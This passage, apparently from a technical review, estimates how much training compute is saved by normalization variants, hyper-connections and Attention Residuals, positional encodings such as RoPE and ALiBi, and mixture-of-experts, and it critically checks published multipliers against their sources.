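| 1.09 | pre-norm LayerNorm | pre-norm RMSNorm | transformer, 3.6M | Gundlach and colleagues |

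The 1.67 comes from a result in which a network with LayerNorm needed 60% as much training as one without it (1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67). Sanderson and colleagues call the network an LSTM, but Ba and colleagues used a GRU, a simpler recurrent network. The 60% compares how long each version took to reach its own best validation score. The normalized version had better final results, so it probably matched the plain version's best score in less than 60% of the training that version needed.

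Even with fewer steps, adding LayerNorm could make training take longer. When Zhang and Sennrich timed this type of model, 100 steps took 12.0 seconds with LayerNorm and 2.1 seconds without. At those speeds, a LayerNorm run with 60% as many steps would take 3.4 times as long. Most of the slowdown probably came from the software, since Ba and colleagues found no significant slowdown in another recurrent model when they used a better memory library.

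Sanderson and colleagues used transformers in their own experiments, which are therefore closer to current practice. They list the baseline only as "None", which presumably means no normalization. LayerNorm lowered the best validation loss from 3.799 to 3.725 in the smaller model and from 3.542 to 3.498 in the larger one. The multiplier was 1.84 for the smaller model and 1.42 for the larger one, but two sizes are too few to show a trend. Both models also trained for 50,000 steps, so the larger one was probably further from its final loss.

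The 1.87 figure from Gundlach and colleagues measures only the effect of moving the normalization, since both versions use RMSNorm. At their width-to-depth ratio, a model this small has only about four layers, so the test provides little evidence about deep networks, where pre-norm should help most.

The BERT figure of 1.4 is the ratio of 700,000 to 500,000 training steps. Xiong and colleagues seem to have swapped the two numbers in the sentence that reports them, since they conclude that pre-norm is faster. They also report a translation model that did about as well after 9 epochs with pre-norm as after 15 with post-norm, another ratio of 1.67. However, they had cut the pre-norm model's learning rate tenfold at epoch 8, while the post-norm model's rate decayed gradually. As in the AlexNet comparisons, measuring just after a sharp cut probably exaggerates the gain.

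The factor of 1.09 for RMSNorm over LayerNorm could be noise. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curve for the modern transformer, a 9% difference in compute at a loss of 5.3 changes the loss by about 0.027. Kaplan and colleagues saw about twice that variation between identical small runs. The equal translation scores also suggest that RMSNorm mainly saves time.

Averaging these figures would mix the benefit of having normalization with the benefit of moving it. Multiplying them would probably count some of the benefit of the better position twice, because Sanderson and colleagues' code reproduces GPT-2, which already uses pre-norm.

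### Stability as a missing benefit

A compute multiplier exists only if the baseline eventually reaches the target. Zhang and Sennrich's transformer without normalization had a BLEU score of zero, so no finite amount of compute is known to make it match the normalized one. Gundlach and colleagues treat the multiplier as undefined in such cases. Researchers can still calculate a multiplier by choosing an easier target or a smaller model, but it won't reflect the baseline's failure to reach the original target.

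The multiplier also depends on the choice of learning rate. Xiong and colleagues trained the pre-norm BERT at a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and the post-norm one at 0.0001, because post-norm diverged at the higher rate. The multiplier of 1.4 therefore includes the benefit of a higher learning rate. Training both models at 0.0001 would have excluded that benefit, while training both at 0.0003 would have produced no multiplier because the post-norm model would not have converged.

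Comparing only successful runs leaves out the compute used by failed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of attempts at a large run fail, on average halfway through, and the developer restarts from scratch. There is then one failure for every two successes, which wastes a quarter of a run's compute per success. A change that prevents these failures has an effective multiplier of 1.25, even if it doesn't alter the loss curves of successful runs. Restarting from a saved checkpoint would waste less compute.

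A comparison at one fixed depth can also miss benefits that appear only in deeper networks. For example, a change that makes a 100-layer network trainable may show no gain in a four-layer test. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this general problem, saying that RMSNorm saves little compute but materially improves the stability and reliability of training.

### Query-key normalization and other variants

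Some later designs are aimed mainly at stability. Query-key normalization applies LayerNorm or RMSNorm to each query and key before the model compares them. Without it, queries and keys can grow during training until attention puts nearly all its weight on one token, which leaves very small gradients for learning a different pattern. With RMSNorm and a learned scale g of 1, a vector with d entries has length √d, so the attention score q · k / √d lies between −√d and √d, or about ±11.3 for d = 128. A larger g can widen this range. The main benefit is a larger range of safe learning rates, so an ablation at a rate that is already safe without the normalization may show a multiplier near 1.

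Another design normalizes on both sides of a block:

x ← x + Norm(F(Norm(x)))

The second normalization controls the size of what the block adds to the residual stream, while the stream stays unnormalized, as in pre-norm. This limits sudden growth in the stream when a block starts producing very large outputs.

Dynamic Tanh, from 2025, replaces normalization with a fixed function:

DyT(x) = g ⊙ tanh(αx) + b

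Here α is a single learned number. With α = 0.5, the vector (9, 1, 3, 3) becomes about (1.00, 0.46, 0.91, 0.91). The function limits extreme values as normalization does, but it needs no mean or root mean square, so each entry can be processed alone. Its developers reported that transformers with Dynamic Tanh matched the performance of normalized ones. Equal performance would mean a compute multiplier of about 1, so any saving would have to come from faster steps.

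### Hyper-connections

In deep networks, pre-norm has the drawback that the residual stream keeps growing, so each new block changes it by a smaller proportion. If every block adds an independent vector of the same length, the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of blocks, and after 100 blocks the next block's output is a tenth as long as the stream. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that features from early layers become diluted and hard for later layers to retrieve.

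Hyper-connections, which date from 2024, replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, give the update as

X ← H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X)

X is a matrix with one row per stream. H_pre combines the streams into one input for the block, H_post distributes the block's output among the streams, and H_res mixes the streams with each other. The block still handles a vector of the ordinary width, so the extra arithmetic is small. In DeepSeek's ablation, learned mixing through H_res accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss.

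H_res is also the source of instability, because every layer multiplies the old stream by another learned matrix, whereas an ordinary residual connection carries it forward unchanged. Amplification of 14% per layer would compound to about 2,600-fold over 60 layers. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues measured a peak amplification of about 3,000 and saw the loss jump around step 12,000. A compute multiplier measured on a smaller, stable model would not have revealed this problem.

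Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires H_res to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. The Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure rescales the rows and columns in turn until they have these sums. Suppose two streams hold 10 and 2, and each keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% of the other's. The new values are 9.2 and 2.8, and the total is still 12. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the mixing can't amplify the signal however many layers there are.

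The extra streams still add memory traffic. With four streams, unoptimized hyper-connections read and write about 34 vectors per token in each layer to maintain the streams, compared with 3 for an ordinary residual connection. Xie and colleagues reduced the overhead by combining operations and recomputing some values instead of storing them. They report that mHC with four streams added 6.7% to training time.

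The constraint may weaken the original benefit. In the two-stream example, each mixing step shrinks the difference between the streams by 20%, so the initial difference of 8 falls to about 0.09 after 20 steps. *DepthBench* (2026), a study of how well residual designs use additional layers, found that the gains from depth were less evident with mHC than with unconstrained hyper-connections. It suggests that this is because repeated mixing makes the streams' older contents hard to tell apart.

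Other developers have tried to relax or improve the constraint. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that doubly stochastic matrices limit what the mixing can express and proposes a different constraint. *xHC* (2026) increases the number of streams, using sparse operations to control the cost. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a smaller change to mHC. Its four-stream version adjusts the scale of H_post because repeated additions could produce extreme values in deep networks.

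### Attention Residuals and the evidence for newer designs

Attention Residuals, from Moonshot's Kimi team, give each layer direct access to the outputs of earlier ones. An ordinary stream adds all earlier outputs with a weight of 1. Attention Residuals replace this sum with a weighted average:

input to layer l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α₍l₋₁₎v₍l₋₁₎

Here v₀ is the token's initial vector and the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers. Each layer scores the normalized outputs against its own learned query vector, and a softmax turns the scores into the weights. Later layers can then look up an earlier output directly rather than recover it from a running total. The change resembles the one from LSTMs to transformers, but it applies to layers instead of tokens.

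Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so a block version adds the outputs within each group of layers and stores only the sum. *DepthBench* found that this version, like mHC, benefited less from additional layers than the full method did.

Qin and colleagues extended Attention Residuals to several streams. They create three extra versions of each stored vector by mixing it with the vectors of preceding tokens, over windows of 4, 8 and 12 tokens. Each version gets its own attention over layers. In a 28-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, this added only 0.5% to the training operations. The team also tested the two older designs:

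| Design | Developers' own result | Result from Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| mHC | stable at 27B parameters; 6.7% more training time | multiplier 1.30; training loss 1.776 at 18B |
| Attention Residuals | multiplier 1.25; tested at 48B | multiplier 1.35; training loss 1.769 at 18B |
| Multi-Stream Attention Residuals | multiplier 1.58; training loss 1.750 at 18B | same team |
| Ordinary residual stream | – | baseline; training loss 1.799 at 18B |

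The developers' figure of 1.25 for Attention Residuals comes secondhand from *Meta-Attention* (2026), which also reports that the largest test used 48 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

Qin and colleagues wanted their own method to win, but that gave them no reason to exaggerate the gains of mHC and Attention Residuals. Their results are therefore fairly good evidence that both designs beat an ordinary residual stream. They are weaker evidence about which of the two is better, because the losses differ by only 0.007, or 0.4%, which a slightly mistuned learning rate could produce.

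The multipliers are at least consistent with the losses. Assuming a scaling exponent of 0.05 to 0.06 and no constant term, the differences in loss would imply multipliers of 1.24 to 1.29 for mHC, 1.32 to 1.40 for Attention Residuals and 1.58 to 1.74 for the multi-stream version.

Another group needs to test the 1.58 figure. Some of that gain may also come from mixing neighboring tokens, which Canon layers do without changing the residual stream. For mHC, adjusting the multiplier of 1.30 for DeepSeek's 6.7% time overhead gives a wall-clock speedup of about 1.22, though the multiplier and the overhead come from different models and hardware.

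According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses mHC and Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, both at the trillion-parameter scale. As with Muon, adoption doesn't measure how much compute the designs save.

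## Positional encodings from sinusoids to RoPE and ALiBi

Attention on its own doesn't account for word order, so a transformer usually gets each token's position from a separate component, the positional encoding. Most current language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). Published compute multipliers for RoPE range from about 1.1 to 1.87, but the 1.7 estimate relies on a model size that doesn't appear in the paper it cites. A rival method, ALiBi, saves compute differently, by letting developers train on shorter texts.

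### Why attention needs positions

Without positional information, a token's key and value in the first layer depend only on the token itself. Swapping two earlier tokens reorders the terms in attention's weighted sum but doesn't change the total. The first layer therefore gives the full stop the same output in "dog bites man." and "man bites dog."

Deeper layers can recover some of the order, because each token in a language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens. "Bites" mixes with "dog" in one sentence and with "man" in the other, and the second layer can use that difference. Attention can also measure position by averaging. If the first token has a value of 1, all others have 0, and the weights are equal, the output at position t is 1/t. A language model can therefore work without a positional encoding, but it has to learn order indirectly.

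### Sinusoidal, learned and relative encodings

The original transformer adds a fixed vector p to each token's vector before the first layer. For position t and vectors with d entries, the entries of p come in pairs:

p(2i) = sin(t / 10000^(2i/d))

p(2i + 1) = cos(t / 10000^(2i/d))

In a sinusoidal encoding, the first sine-cosine pair repeats about every 6 tokens and the last only after tens of thousands, so together the pairs can distinguish both nearby and distant positions. GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead learn one vector for each position during training, up to a fixed maximum, and have no vector for positions beyond it.

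Both methods encode absolute positions, although the distance between two words often matters more. Relative encodings put the distance into attention itself. For a query at position m and a key at position n, a 2018 method by Shaw and colleagues adds a learned vector for the distance m − n to the key, and treats all distances beyond a limit as equal. Google's T5 model uses a simpler version, which adds one learned number b to the score:

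score = q · k + b(m − n)

ALiBi (attention with linear biases), from Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, replaces the learned number with a fixed penalty:

score = q · k / √d − s(m − n)

The slope s differs between attention heads, the parallel copies of attention within a layer. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. If the current token and a token 10 positions back match the query equally well, the head with the steepest slope gives the earlier token 0.7% (e^(−5)) of the current token's weight, while the head with the gentlest slope gives it 96%.

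### How RoPE works

RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced, rotates queries and keys instead of adding anything to them. Take a query and a key with two entries each, and rotate each by an angle θ for every position:

1. Write the query as an arrow of length |q| at angle a, and the key as one of length |k| at angle b.
2. Rotation leaves the lengths alone and changes the angles to a + mθ and b + nθ.
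3. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them.
4. The score is therefore |q||k| cos(a − b + (m − n)θ), which contains m and n only through their difference.

For a numerical check, let q = (2, 1), k = (1, 1) and θ = 30°:

| Query and key positions | Distance | Rotated query | Rotated key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 2 | (−2.23, 0.13) | (−1.00, 1.00) | 2.37 |
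| 12 and 10 | 2 | (2.00, 1.00) | (1.37, −0.37) | 2.37 |
| 12 and 11 | 1 | (2.00, 1.00) | (1.37, 0.37) | 3.10 |
| 12 and 12 | 0 | (2.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 1.00) | 3.00 |

The first two rows have different positions but the same distance, and their scores match.

A real query has more than two entries, so RoPE splits its d entries into d/2 pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, θᵢ = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d) radians per token for pair i. With 128 entries, the fastest pair turns 57° per token and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the pairs respond to distance at different scales and so play different roles.

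Su and colleagues also prove that an upper bound on the score falls as distance grows, and they present this "long-term decay" as a good fit for language. Individual scores can still rise with distance, as in the table, where the score is higher at distance 1 than at distance 0.

RoPE adds no parameters and little arithmetic, but it can still slow training. With the first implementation Press and colleagues tried, training on 512-token texts ran at 20,000 words per second, compared with 28,500 for sinusoids. That slowdown would have cancelled nearly all of a compute multiplier of 1.44. They later learned that better code would reduce the slowdown to 2%. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) still describes the overhead of existing implementations as "non-negligible" and proposes an equivalent calculation that runs faster on some AI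 chips.

### Measured multipliers for RoPE

Gundlach and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.44 for RoPE over sinusoidal encoding, in a model with 3.6 million parameters and texts of 128 tokens. On their fitted curve, that is a loss difference of about 0.11, roughly twice the variation that Kaplan and colleagues saw between identical runs, so the gain is probably real. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain to depend on text length, which they did not vary. They also cite a 2021 EleutherAI blog post that reported a gain of 10% to 30%, or a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.3.

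In nanoGPT experiments, Sanderson and colleagues measured 1.87 for RoPE with about 50 million parameters and 1.35 with about 110 million. Their baseline, the same one they used for LayerNorm, probably had learned positions, like GPT-2, rather than sinusoids. It also seems to have had no normalization, which makes it an unusual baseline for testing RoPE.

RoPE's gain seems to shrink as models grow when measured by the two multipliers, but to increase when measured by loss. RoPE lowered the best validation loss by 0.074 in the smaller model and by 0.144 in the larger one. The larger model's results are also inconsistent. Sparse attention, another variant in that experiment, reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542) but has a multiplier of 0.964. Under the stated method, any variant that gets below the baseline's final loss within the 50,000 steps must have a multiplier of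 at least 1. At least one of those numbers must be wrong, which makes the multiplier of 1.35 less trustworthy too.

Press and colleagues found almost no difference between RoPE and sinusoids in a model with 247 million parameters trained on Wikipedia text. At a length of 512 tokens, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 20.07 with RoPE and 20.05 with sinusoids. At 3,072 tokens, it was 18.57 with RoPE and 18.67 with sinusoids, a gap smaller than the variation between sinusoidal runs. However, the model was trained on the same 103 million tokens 205 times, so any early lead in learning speed could have disappeared by the end. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict the multipliers.

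RoPE also did only slightly better in the translation test by Su and colleagues, scoring 27.5 BLEU against 27.3 for the original transformer. In their BERT-style training, where a model fills in hidden words, loss fell faster with RoPE, but both models used the same learning rate and the paper describes no search for better ones. Su and colleagues say they cannot thoroughly explain the faster convergence.

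A multiplier of 1.1 to 1.4 fits most of this evidence. Multiplying it by the gains from other components tends to overstate the combined gain.

### The RoFormer calculation

Sanderson and colleagues also estimated RoPE's multiplier from published results. RoFormer is a version of BERT with RoPE. They took BERT to have 110 million parameters and RoFormer 65 million, with both trained for 100,000 steps and performing about equally well on GLUE, a set of language tests. Since they treat compute as proportional to parameters times steps, the steps cancel:

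110 million / 65 million ≈ 1.7

The BERT figure of 110 million parameters is right, and MosaicML, which trained its own version of BERT, gives the same number for the standard base model. But the RoFormer paper never gives a size of 65 million. It describes replacing only the positional encoding in that same base model.

RoPE has no learned parameters, so switching BERT to it could at most remove the table of learned positions, which has 512 positions with 768 numbers each, or about 0.4 million parameters. RoFormer should therefore have about 109.6 million parameters, and dividing BERT's 110 million by that gives 1.004. The 65 million figure may come from the smaller of the two original transformers, which has that many parameters and which Su and colleagues modified for their translation test.

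The assumption of equal performance fails as well:

| Task | BERT | RoFormer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 88.9 | 89.5 | +0.6 |
| SST-2 | 93.5 | 90.7 | −2.8 |
| QNLI | 90.5 | 88.0 | −2.5 |
| STS-B | 85.8 | 87.0 | +1.2 |
| QQP | 71.2 | 86.4 | +15.2 |
| MNLI (two test sets) | 84.6 / 83.4 | 80.2 / 79.8 | −4.4 / −3.6 |

RoFormer scores higher than BERT on three tasks and lower on three, and its 15-point lead on QQP is probably not real. The BERT scores are copied from the original BERT paper and come from GLUE's hidden test set, while RoFormer's come from the validation set. The original BERT also trained for a million steps on batches of 256 texts, while RoFormer trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 64.

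The 1.7 estimate should be discarded. It is close to the measured 1.87 and 1.35 only by coincidence, so it isn't independent support for them. Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless cite it as the Sanderson estimate and compare it with their own 44%.

### ALiBi and training on shorter texts

Press and colleagues make a different kind of claim for ALiBi: a developer can train on short texts and then run the model on longer ones. They tested this by training models on 512 tokens of Wikipedia text at a time and measuring perplexity on longer inputs:

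| Input length | Sinusoidal | RoPE | T5 bias | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.05 | 20.07 | 19.65 | 19.73 |
| 1,012 | 43.54 | 21.37 | 18.79 | 18.73 |
| 2,512 | 132.41 | 31.58 | 20.41 | 18.41 |
| 15,512 | 406.01 | 79.25 | out of memory | 18.31 |

The sinusoidal model fails on inputs slightly longer than those it was trained on, and the RoPE model fails on somewhat longer ones, while the ALiBi model keeps improving slightly as inputs get longer. An ALiBi model trained on 512-token inputs and run on 3,072-token inputs reached a perplexity of 18.40, against 18.67 for a sinusoidal model trained on 3,072-token inputs, and it trained 1.84 times as fast.

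The main test used 1.3 billion parameters and a much larger dataset. At equal training and test lengths, ALiBi had no advantage:

| Trained on | Run on | Sinusoidal | ALiBi | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 9.15 | 9.16 | 5,900 |
| 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 8.83 | 8.84 | 6,700 |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 48.85 | 8.92 | 5,900 |

A multiplier measured at a fixed length would be about 1, which would not capture the benefit in the last row. A sinusoidal model trained on 1,024 tokens fails when tested on 2,048, so it has no useful multiplier at that length. It is more sensible to compare ALiBi trained on 1,024 tokens with sinusoids trained on 2,048. In that comparison, ALiBi uses 12% fewer GPU-hours but has slightly worse perplexity.

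The saving comes from the attention compute that 6ND omits. With that compute included, this model, which has 25 layers and vectors of 2,048 entries, takes about 7% more operations per token to train on sequences of 2,048 tokens than on sequences of 1,024. The saving would be larger at longer lengths.

Press and colleagues' main claim is that ALiBi trains 11% faster, an average over five points in the run. They also report that ALiBi leads at equal training time, with 8.92 against 9.01 for the sinusoidal model. But they stopped the sinusoidal model after 44,200 of its 50,000 updates, and it reached 8.83 when it finished the run. Stopping early put it at a disadvantage if its learning rate was still falling, as is usual at that stage.

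### Whether ALiBi uses the extra text

A model can reach lower perplexity on longer inputs without using distant tokens. Evaluations normally cut the text into separate segments, and the first tokens of each segment have little context. In segments of 512 tokens, one token in eight has fewer than 64 tokens before it, compared with one in 48 in segments of 3,072. Press and colleagues conclude that most of ALiBi's gain on longer inputs comes from this drop in the share of tokens with little context.

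Another test used overlapping segments, which give nearly every scored token plenty of context. The ALiBi model trained on 512-token sequences scored 18.30, worse than the 17.95 of the sinusoidal model trained on 3,072-token sequences. This reversed the earlier result, which had favored short training.

*Receptive Field Alignment Enables Transformer Length Extrapolation* (Chi et al., 2022) found that ALiBi makes no use of tokens further away than its training length, because its penalties grow with distance. Even in the gentlest of eight heads, a token 2,000 positions back gets only 0.04% of the weight of an equally relevant current token. ALiBi therefore behaves much like a sliding window. It takes little compute and keeps a model stable on long inputs by limiting the effect of unfamiliar distances, but it works poorly if the model has to find a fact many pages back.

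ALiBi also seems to work poorly when the training texts are very short. MosaicML's documentation page *ALiBi* reports a lower perplexity (23.49 against 24.11) for a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained with ALiBi on texts a quarter of the normal length. But performance dropped significantly at training lengths of 128 tokens or less. Gundlach and colleagues trained at a length of 128 tokens, so their setup would have been a poor test of ALiBi.

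### Extending RoPE to longer texts

RoPE has become the usual choice despite its poor results in the extrapolation test, partly because developers found ways to extend it to longer sequences after most of the training is done. It extrapolates poorly because longer sequences rotate some pairs of dimensions by larger angles than any they reached in training. In a model trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, the slowest of 64 pairs turns by at most 27°, but at 16,384 tokens it reaches 108°.

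Dividing every position by four brings the angle back to 27°, but it also cuts the fastest pair's turn per token from 57° to 14°, which makes neighboring words harder to tell apart. YaRN (Peng et al., 2023) leaves the fast pairs unchanged, slows the slow pairs by the full factor and blends the two treatments for those in between. It also adjusts the scale of the attention scores. A short period of further training on long texts then adapts the model.

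The extra training can take little compute. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on texts of about 4,000 tokens, then used YaRN to extend its context to 32,000 and then 128,000. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the extension took 119,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train the model, or 4%. Like ALiBi, this approach keeps most of the training on short texts, but the model also trains on some long ones.

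Some open models now apply RoPE to only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 rotates 64 of the 192 entries in each query and key, so the other 128 compare content regardless of distance. Meta's Llama 4 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, both from 2025, omit positional encoding from some layers (one in four in SmolLM3). These layers get information about token order from the layers that use RoPE and from the causal mask, which limits each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens.

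Some evidence supports removing positional encodings altogether. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small models on reasoning and arithmetic problems and tested them on longer ones. Models with no positional encoding did better overall than those with ALiBi, RoPE or the T5 bias. The result is limited to small models and artificial tasks, and it doesn't measure how much compute the models need to reach a given loss.

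## Mixture-of-experts

A dense transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. It can therefore have far more parameters than a dense model that uses the same compute per token. Published compute multipliers for MoE range from under 2 to about 20, and much of the disagreement comes from comparing against different dense models.

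### How a router chooses experts

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, describe the usual procedure. Each MoE layer has N experts and a small matrix W, the router. It handles a token's vector x in four steps:

1. Multiply W by x, which gives one score per expert.
2. Turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function.
3. Pick the k experts with the highest probabilities.
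4. Run only those experts on x, multiply each output by its probability and add the results.

Suppose a layer has four experts and a token gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the layer outputs 0.64 · E₁(x) + 0.24 · E₂(x) and doesn't run the other two experts. The router can learn because its probabilities appear in the output, so gradients flow through them to the router. Researchers had conjectured that the router needed at least two experts per token to learn, but Fedus and colleagues got better results with one for the same training time.

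A router can also send most tokens to a few favorites. The experts sit on different chips, so an overloaded expert delays the rest. Fedus and colleagues therefore cap each expert at its equal share of the batch times a capacity factor. With 1,024 tokens, four experts and a factor of 1.25, the cap is 320. If 400 tokens pick the first expert, 80 of them skip the layer and continue along the residual stream unchanged. To keep such cases rare, a penalty joins the training loss:

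penalty = 0.01 · N · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here f is the fraction of tokens that go to an expert, and P is the average probability the router gives that expert. With four experts, the penalty is 0.01 if they are used equally and 0.04 if the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1. In these experiments, typically less than 1% of tokens skipped a layer.

### Total and active parameters

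DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, has 256 ordinary experts in each MoE layer, plus a shared expert that runs on every token. The router picks eight of the 256. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the size of each part, from which the active parameters follow:

| Part of one MoE layer | Parameters stored | Parameters active per token |
|---|---|---|
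| Attention | 187 million | 187 million |
| Router | 2 million | 2 million |
| Experts, 44 million each | 11,318 million (257 experts) | 396 million (9 experts) |
| Total | 11,507 million | 585 million |

The model's first three layers are dense, and their feed-forward blocks also have 396 million parameters. An MoE layer therefore does about the same amount of arithmetic as a dense one but stores nearly 29 times as many feed-forward parameters.

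The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Training compute is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same run would have taken about 18 times as much compute if every parameter had been active.

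### What each comparison holds equal

Three of the published ratios come from comparing pairs of trained models. Fedus and colleagues compared their MoE models with Google's dense T5 models. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai and colleagues (2024) compared a 16-billion-parameter MoE model with DeepSeek's own dense 7B model. Sanderson and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B.

| Sparse and dense model | Ratio | Equal in both | Main differences |
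|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-Base (64 experts) and T5-Base | 7.5 in steps, about 7 in time | operations per token, data, chips | 3.8 billion parameters against 223 million |
| Switch-Base and T5-Large | 2.5 in time | data, chips | T5-Large uses 3.5 times as many operations per token |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B and DeepSeek 7B | 2.5 in operations | amount of data, developer | 16 billion parameters against 7 billion |
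| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B | 11 in GPU-hours | benchmark scores, roughly | data, chips, precision, attention, post-training |

Sanderson and colleagues adopted the first ratio, rounded to 7, as their estimate for MoE. Switch-Base reached at step 60,000 the loss that T5-Base reached at step 450,000. But T5-Base was very small for such a long run. If its batches held about a million tokens, as in the paper's later runs, it was trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, about 100 times the usual compute-optimal amount. A developer with that much compute would have trained a larger dense model and reached the same loss sooner. The speedup is only 2.5 when the comparison is with T5-Large.

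*Switch Transformers* also reports a benchmark from which the savings in operations and in time can be calculated separately. T5-Large took 131 hours to reach a loss of 1.50, and the quickest Switch-Base model, with 128 experts, took 63, a wall-clock speedup of 2.1. At 470 and 1,000 examples per second, the two processed almost the same number of examples. T5-Large used 3.5 times as many operations on each, so the compute multiplier was about 3.4. The speedup was smaller than the compute multiplier because of routing. T5-Base, which uses as many operations per token as Switch-Base, processed 1,600 examples per second. At those speeds, a 7.5-fold saving in steps would make Switch-Base only 4.7 times as fast to train as T5-Base. That is hard to reconcile with the sevenfold saving in time, although the number of experts differed.

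The DeepSeekMoE ratio of 2.5 (1 / 0.4) comes from a model that matched DeepSeek 7B with about 40% of the compute. The comparison is cleaner than most because the same developer trained both models on the same amount of data. The ratio describes a fairly dense MoE model, with about 17% of its parameters active, compared with 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

The factor of 11 is 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama divided by 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3. Sanderson and colleagues consider the Switch figure more reliable.

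The ratio barely changes when measured in operations instead of hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11.6 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. Both runs therefore performed roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format that chips can process faster, so routing and communication probably offset most of that speedup.

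The larger problem is that the ratio of 11 compares two complete training recipes, so it does not isolate the effect of the experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes a new attention design, training to predict several tokens ahead, and a post-training stage that used outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. That post-training could raise benchmark scores with little additional compute. Meta kept a standard architecture and attributed its gains over earlier Llama models mainly to better data and larger scale.

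### The estimate of at most 2

After reading five earlier studies, Gundlach and colleagues put the multiplier for mixture-of-experts (MoE) at no more than 2. They use 2 in their combined totals. A 2021 study of image models reported slightly less than 2, and a 2024 study comparing models at equal compute suggested substantially less. They gave little weight to a third study with larger gains because it did not compare models at equal compute, and they describe a fourth as noisy. Neither they nor the Chicago team trained any MoE models. Josephson says the Chicago team could not feasibly implement a full one.

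Their fifth source is an early version of Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, which addresses a different question: whether an MoE model can beat a dense model with the same training compute, data and total number of parameters. Li and colleagues trained nearly 200 models with about two billion parameters and more than 50 with about seven billion. They chose the shape of the dense models carefully and used a scaling law to set the learning rate and batch size of every run.

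With total size and compute fixed, a model that activates fewer parameters can train on more tokens. Li and colleagues found that, at two billion parameters and 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best models activated about 20% of their parameters, and models that activated about 15% to 48% beat the dense model. The best MoE model's validation loss was 0.0064 bits per character lower than the dense model's, and 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model of the same size trained with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two dense results gives a compute multiplier of about 1.4.

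This low figure is compatible with much higher ones, because an MoE model normally benefits from having many more parameters than its dense competitor, and this design rules that out. The comparison is right for a developer who is short of memory, but it is little guide to how much compute a developer with plenty of memory could save.

The MoE model also needed 4.6 times as many tokens. To equalize the data as well, Li and colleagues repeated a smaller dataset, up to about eight times in the sparsest models. The loss rose only slightly and was still lower than the dense model's. After fine-tuning, a seven-billion-parameter MoE model trained on fresh data beat a dense model with 1.9 times the compute on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The version trained on repeated data beat the dense model on only four, and scored 24.6% on MMLU, a four-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. The dense model's additional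 compute gave it an advantage in these comparisons, but the evidence for MoE at strictly equal resources is still mainly its lower loss.

### Does the multiplier grow with compute?

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022) fitted the first broad scaling laws for sparse models. It treated parameters and compute as separate quantities and derived an "effective parameter count" that puts dense and sparse models on one curve. The models covered five orders of magnitude in size, and the advantage of routing shrank as they grew.

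*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ant Group's Ling team, reached the opposite conclusion and attributed the disagreement to training data. Clark and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, but MoE models need more data than dense ones to use a given compute budget well. In Tian and colleagues' fits, the best MoE model at 10²² FLOP uses 44% less compute per token than the best dense model and trains on 1.8 times as many tokens. With a fixed dataset, larger MoE models would be increasingly undertrained, so their advantage would seem to fade.

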